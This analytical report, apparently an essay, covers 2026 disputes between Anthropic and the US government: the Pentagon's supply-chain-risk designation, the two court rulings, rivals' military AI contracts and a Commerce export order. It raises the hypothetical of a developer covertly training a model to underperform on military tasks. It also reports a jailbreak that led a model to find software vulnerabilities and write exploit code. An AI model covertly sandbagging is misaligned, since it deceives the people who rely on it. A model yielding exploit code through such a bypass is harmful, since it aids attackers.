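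One threat treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. Lin took this conflict as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It is plausible that Hegseth was simply bargaining with every power he could think of, but that explanation doesn't help the government much in court, because a supplier that might sabotage its product is a risk whether or not it signs a contract.

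Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The president announced his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase Claude out and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

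Amodei had already offered that help more than once. In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The government was accusing the company of endangering American troops while insisting that it continue to supply them. The Pentagon had a practical reason to want this, since it had no replacement ready.

Other agencies acted within hours, including some with no military role. GSA removed Claude from the service through which it offers AI models to other agencies. The regulator of the housing lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped using Claude, and State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons ordered Anthropic to stop work.

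More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." It had an incentive to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection. Even so, a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the value of its two-year Pentagon agreement. Hegseth's threat to punish the company therefore put much more of its revenue at risk than his threat to stop buying from it.

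The negotiations continued anyway. On March 2 Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat," and on March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation. On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the fear, Anthropic's signature would not have removed it, although Michael might have believed he could trust a company willing to sign.

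### One company, two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to a designation under the second law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

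| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest description of the conduct | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

The two cases diverged early. On March 26 Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. It removed the labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

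On April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, while civilian agencies were free to use it.

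### Judge Lin's ruling

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto." Lin replied that the law is aimed at hidden attacks, that Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

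The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must decide in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six committees identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

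Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael's four-page memo justifying it was dated the following Monday. The reasons then changed. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he raised only the risk of harmful updates. By summer, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

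Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with the company, and conceded that no statute authorized the order. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude.

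The ruling did not require the department to accept the two bans. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic had never argued otherwise. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the appeals court opens by denying that the case is about "forcing the Department of War to do business with Anthropic." A complete victory in both courts would have protected the company from punishment without obliging the military to accept its terms.

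### The government's case

The government's best argument concerns models that Anthropic had not yet built. AI improves so fast that the Pentagon has to keep adopting new versions, and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. Nobody can predict everything a model will do by inspecting its weights. Anthropic had also told the court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded.

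A developer with such strong convictions, and no other way to enforce its limits, has a motive to train the model to refuse the banned tasks or do them worse, and it could do so without telling the customer. The customer would easily notice a flat refusal but could take a long time to notice slightly worse work on certain military problems.

Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every model before use, giving it requests that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a change Anthropic had made.

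That is a serious gap in the government's case, though tests can only cover the situations that testers think of. Courts usually let the military decide how much uncertainty to accept in a weapon or an intelligence system. But every AI supplier creates the same uncertainty, and the government distinguished Anthropic mainly by saying that it no longer trusted the company.

An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the January raid in Venezuela. This gave the Pentagon a more concrete reason for distrust, because Michael believed the existing terms clearly permitted using Claude there.

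The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence or about the legality or morality of the raid. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use in the raid, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The incident was a good reason to ask for written assurances or look for another supplier, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

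The Pentagon also said it needed a designation to deal with contractors. It could stop buying Claude itself by ordinary means, but this might not remove Claude from products other companies supplied. Lin pointed out that Michael did not mention this problem in his memo, and that existing rules already restrict large subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

The question underlying these technical points is who should decide how the military fights. In the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, Thayer argued that the decision belongs to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but they cannot remove Amodei. Thayer still agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security.

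Anthropic had much more support. The appeals court's opinion lists fifteen briefs on Anthropic's side, from groups including retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. One came from Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analyzed the government's powers under the Defense Production Act.

### The appeals court's decision

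Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May 19 appeals court hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon would soon need a different model, because in three months AI would be "totally different from the AI of today." Katsas wrote the September 25 decision upholding the section 4713 designation, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

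Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main steps of Katsas's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and Katsas held that this does not require a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

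Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch." Katsas answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber." The Pentagon's control over when to install a model had persuaded Lin that there was no emergency, but Katsas thought this control gave little protection, because the Pentagon could refuse a new version only by keeping one that was going out of date.

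Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could remove Claude completely without first studying every use by every contractor. Anthropic complained that it had received no advance notice, but Katsas ruled that any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. Lin had found that similar failures under section 3252 were not harmless. She relied partly on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself ruled that the Pentagon should have given the technology company Hesai a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

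The two rulings don't formally conflict. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But his reading of section 4713 is very broad. Every AI developer shapes its model's behavior in training, and most train their models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, section 4713 could apply to any of them, and the secretary would decide which ones the Pentagon excludes based on a judgment about national security.

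### Punishment for speech or for refusing a contract

Lin and Katsas disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's answer to the free-speech claim. He noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause, despite Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling."

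Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. The two bans had been in force for two years without causing any alarm, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticized the government's position. Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology." Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press."

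The sequence of events cannot show whether the government acted against Anthropic because of its speech or its position on the contract, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the company's final answer on the contract and a public criticism of the government. The judges also assigned the burden of proof differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused its exclusion. Lin held that once Anthropic had shown speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have acted anyway.

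Katsas better explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. On February 24 Hegseth offered to leave the company alone if it accepted the contract term, and there is no sign that he asked Amodei to stop giving interviews. But Lin's explanation fits the broader measures better, because a dispute over military contract terms does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth told military contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic. The courts also ruled on different measures, since only Lin had the two sweeping directives before her.

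### The dissent and the rehearing petition

At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach." In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive acts, because the law lists it with sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

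She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier that does little business with the government might still refuse. But one that sells mainly to the military and its contractors could lose most of its customers, so even the possibility of a designation would weaken its position in any negotiation over how its technology is used.

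Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

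Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. That criticism will be less persuasive to judges who distrust committee reports and floor speeches as guides to a law's meaning. Henderson's argument is harder for them to dismiss because it is based on the statute's text.

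The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Until the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### How long the replacement took

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 1. By September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of its Claude use to other models. It declared the changeover finished in October, between seven and eight months after Hegseth's announcement.

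The declared end of the transition falls between the three months and the year that Defense One's sources had estimated in February, but the sources may have been estimating something else. Moving users to another model does not show that it works as well, and the last tenth of the work may have been the hardest. Reports conflicted about Maven, the military's main AI system for analyzing intelligence and identifying targets, so Claude may have remained there longer.

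The Pentagon managed the change during a war with Iran, which suggests that it was less dependent on Claude than officials had feared in February. The change was also unusually easy, because rivals were ready to accept "all lawful uses" and Anthropic kept its service running while they moved in. Cutting off the service would have given the government good evidence for its claim that the company could not be trusted in wartime.

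### The agencies that wanted Mythos

On April 7, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos. The company offered it to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

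The government was interested in working with Anthropic. Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials on April 17, seven weeks after the president had written that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was drawing up procedures for agencies to use Mythos. The same reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it.

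Lin thought this demand was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its software. The government submitted no evidence to explain it. The government could have argued that looking for flaws in code is less dangerous than planning an operation, because experts can check each flaw before anyone acts on it. But a saboteur would also welcome the chance to examine a government's most important software, so the agencies that deployed Mythos must have trusted Anthropic considerably.

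Mythos was another Anthropic product that the government wanted, but this one was outside the dispute over weapons and surveillance. Lin's account of the talks contains no sign that Anthropic made access conditional on the Pentagon withdrawing its designation or accepting the two bans.

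## Other AI developers' military contracts and the June 2026 export order

Anthropic would have had more leverage if its rivals had also refused. By February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had signed an agreement letting the military use its model Grok on classified systems. OpenAI signed a similar agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google signed one on April 27. The government's June export order placed restrictions on Anthropic's sales to customers with no connection to the military.

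### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published parts of its contract the day after signing. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," which is essentially the term Anthropic refused. OpenAI also announced three "red lines": its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

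The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The Pentagon writes its own policy and could drop that requirement. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so later changes would not loosen the limit. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI appears to be wrong, based on the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court cases. The contract cites the directive that requires testing of autonomous systems by its date, January 25, 2023. But the published clause on human control has no date, so OpenAI's argument is weaker for human control, which matters more than testing.

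The original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added on March 2 that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The new wording also covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. That could be a real concession, because US agencies have bought such data without warrants. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

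*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, identifies two weaknesses in the added text. The ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws," which Tillipman reads as leaving the Pentagon to decide what it covers. The word "intentionally" may also exempt information about Americans that the system produces while doing something else.

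### Who controls the safeguards

OpenAI's technical safeguards may protect its red lines better than the contract's wording does. The company kept "full discretion" over its *safety stack*, the classifiers and other software that screen how people use a model. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on military devices, which it says lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had handed over a finished model and could neither see nor block the military's requests. OpenAI therefore kept more practical control than Anthropic did, although it claimed less authority over the Pentagon in its contract.

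This also weakens the government's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. But a company that runs its own safety software in the cloud could block a request during one. The government could answer that it trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had agreed that the law would set the limits.

OpenAI argues that its model could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to work without a connection. But some of the LUCAS drones used against Iran carried satellite terminals, and a drone with such a link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center.

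Tillipman notes that the published terms also do not settle which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful request. In his January memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." That wording could cover software as well as contract terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On Altman's account, OpenAI's control over its safeguards depends on keeping its models better than that competitor's.

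The Pentagon tried to get a more compliant model from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after the outlet sued for the records, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said it was not final. The outlet had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text, so the released papers do not show whether OpenAI agreed to anything like the requested term.

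A second article on the same records, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), reports that OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also be "in the loop." Staff on site could notice misuse that software missed. But their job under the contract is to help the government use the system, and Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The contract has a section titled "System Oversight," which might explain what the staff can do about misuse, but the government blacked out all of it.

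### Google and xAI

Google accepted less control over its safeguards than OpenAI did. The main account of its deal comes from The Information, which relied on one anonymous source. According to Reuters's summary of that report in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose," and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

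The agreement says that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to both uses, in which case the Pentagon could carry out domestic mass surveillance as long as people supervised it. The agreement also says that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making."

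Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). More than 600 Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse all classified work, because they thought such uses could happen without their knowing or being able to stop them. Google said it was providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms and still opposed both uses without appropriate human oversight.

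Much less is known about xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and cites a defense official who confirmed the agreement. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of xAI and Google. The papers it had for those companies contained no oversight section, but the contracts it had not received might.

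| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Who first decides what is lawful | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, and Google has no veto | Presumably the Pentagon |
| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them on request | Not public |
| Company staff | Engineers work with the military, with safety researchers involved | Not public | Not public |
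| If the Pentagon breaks the terms | OpenAI says it can end the contract | Not public | Not public |

The Pentagon got better terms on safeguards from Google in April than from OpenAI in February. The Pentagon may have bargained harder once it had two other suppliers for classified work, or Google may have cared less about keeping control.

### If the Pentagon breaks a contract

OpenAI's right to end its contract would not stop misuse as it happened. The company would first have to learn of the misuse. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money later, but the AI agreements seem to be *other transactions*, a flexible type of contract outside the main federal purchasing rules. Tillipman points out that the law on contract disputes does not cover these, so each company has only the remedies it negotiated.

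Ending the contract might not work in wartime either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep using Claude if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop before a replacement was ready. OpenAI therefore has a better chance of enforcing its limits by blocking a request in advance than by going to court afterwards.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for limits that follow the law. Congress and the courts can change or interpret the law for every supplier at once. Three companies with three sets of rules could leave officers unsure which model they may use for what. Tillipman objects that the government often decides alone, on the spot, what is lawful, and that a supplier's formal dispute would take months or years to resolve. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. Congress was far from doing so in April,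 although one advocacy group had proposed a "five-second rule" to ensure a person has time to think before an AI weapon fires.

The government also relies on AI developers to assess the risks of their own products. The four original contracts of July 2025 required the developers to forecast those risks, advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. The Pentagon had a similar problem in 1953, when it relied on AT&T's own account of how badly a breakup would hurt weapons work, though it can now compare answers from several AI developers.

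### The civilian contract clause

The General Services Administration tried to put a similar rule in civilian agencies' contracts. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was public by early March. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it gave the government an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting commercial terms. The draft also barred systems from refusing to answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies," so it covered the model's behavior as well as the contract terms.

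The draft also applied to developers with no government contract. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model on standard terms it could not negotiate. Small companies in that position might have had to choose between their government customers and their AI supplier.

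In June, GSA published a new version of the clause that pulled back from the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that GSA issued the clause around October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking. Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reports that it took effect on October 19 with changes that industry groups had requested. Since suppliers were winning concessions at each stage, GSA probably did not restore the full license. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order did not depend on the GSA clause.

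### The export order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

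Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction, even if the product is not on an export control list. Most export rules apply to everyone who sells a listed product. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters do not need the interagency review that license applications go through. The department can therefore issue them very quickly and without any other department's approval.

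### The report from Amazon

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kessler would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself.

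Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company says no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all new frontier releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

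Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable gave attackers anything new. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, but others can easily repeat its tests because most of the models were publicly available.

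The government's best argument concerns the underlying model, not this one technique. Anthropic described Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable's users. Officials who learn of one gap in the safeguards cannot immediately know whether there are worse ones, and they cannot undo an attack by blocking access later. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked. It is harder to see why the order had to cover every foreigner, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff.

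### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited both a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there was no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

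A person who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

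The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a great many questions, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary programs. An engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

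A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the order a week later. Even an order this short can seriously harm a company before a judge rules on whether it is legal.

### The terms of release

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable stayed under the controls. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

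A second letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the department relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing Anthropic's current and future models. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

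Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to important new models, staff to work with, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of previous cooperation. None of the published commitments mentioned autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

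Cutting off a supplier's other customers can hurt it far more than canceling a contract. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it was preparing to go public. The government had similar power over satellite imaging companies through shutter control, but those companies had accepted the condition in their licenses before launch, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction three days after releasing the product.

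The order only stopped Anthropic from supplying people, so it could not give the military a version of Claude without limits. It also hurt the government, because federal agencies were among the users who lost access to Mythos and needed the June 26 exemption to get it back. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the shutdown was delaying defensive work.

### Was it retaliation?

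Some commentators saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal in February. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery." There is no public evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the order. The Amazon report offers another explanation, and the government did not ask Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms in exchange for lifting the controls.

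OpenAI's experience also counts against the retaliation theory. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes," yet *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, which could suggest harsher treatment. But according to Politico, as cited by Bove, Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the government may have issued the order because those requests had failed.

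An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what authority the government had to make the next developer take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

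## What the cases share and where they differ

AT&T, SpaceX, Anthropic and most of the other suppliers described so far were hard to replace when their disputes with the government began, so we cannot tell how much being hard to replace mattered by comparing them only with one another. Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025 were easier to replace, and both still withdrew from military work.

### Google and Project Maven

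Project Maven was a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. Google signed a contract for it in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018. On June 1 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It promised to keep working until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, and it did not rule out other military AI contracts, The Intercept (2018) reported.

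Maven continued without Google, and by 2026 it used Claude. AI News (2019), citing Business Insider, names Palantir as the company that took over Google's work, while Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon. Both could be right if the Pentagon divided the work.

Google's refusal did not last either. It signed its classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, although hundreds of employees objected again. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) compares the two protests and concludes that the employees now seem to have limited leverage.

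Google asked to leave, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay on its own terms. There is no public sign that the Pentagon punished Google for leaving. Google's nine months' notice made its departure easier to accept, but Anthropic also offered an orderly exit, so notice alone can't explain the milder response. Google's contract covered a single project, while other contractors had built Claude into products across the department.

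### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft objected to a particular use of its cloud service, Azure. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls there in 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that the unit had concluded its own systems could not hold the calls of an entire population. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

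The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine exposed the program on August 6, 2025. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Microsoft could shut off the service but had trouble finding out when it should. Because it had promised its customers privacy, its investigators looked only at the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Mednick and Burke reported in *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* that the company would not say how it would stop the military, which had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, from moving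 the work to one of them.

The surveillance probably continued elsewhere. Within days of the August article, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials, who had reason to play down the loss, told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did no operational damage. Neither the military nor Amazon confirmed the move. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites only public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor.

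Four years earlier, Israel had prepared for a supplier's refusal. Its $1.2 billion Nimbus contract of 2021 forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaks their terms of service. If they did, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties, according to leaked documents described in a +972 Magazine investigation that The Wire republished. The companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept this. Google says its terms of service do govern the contract.

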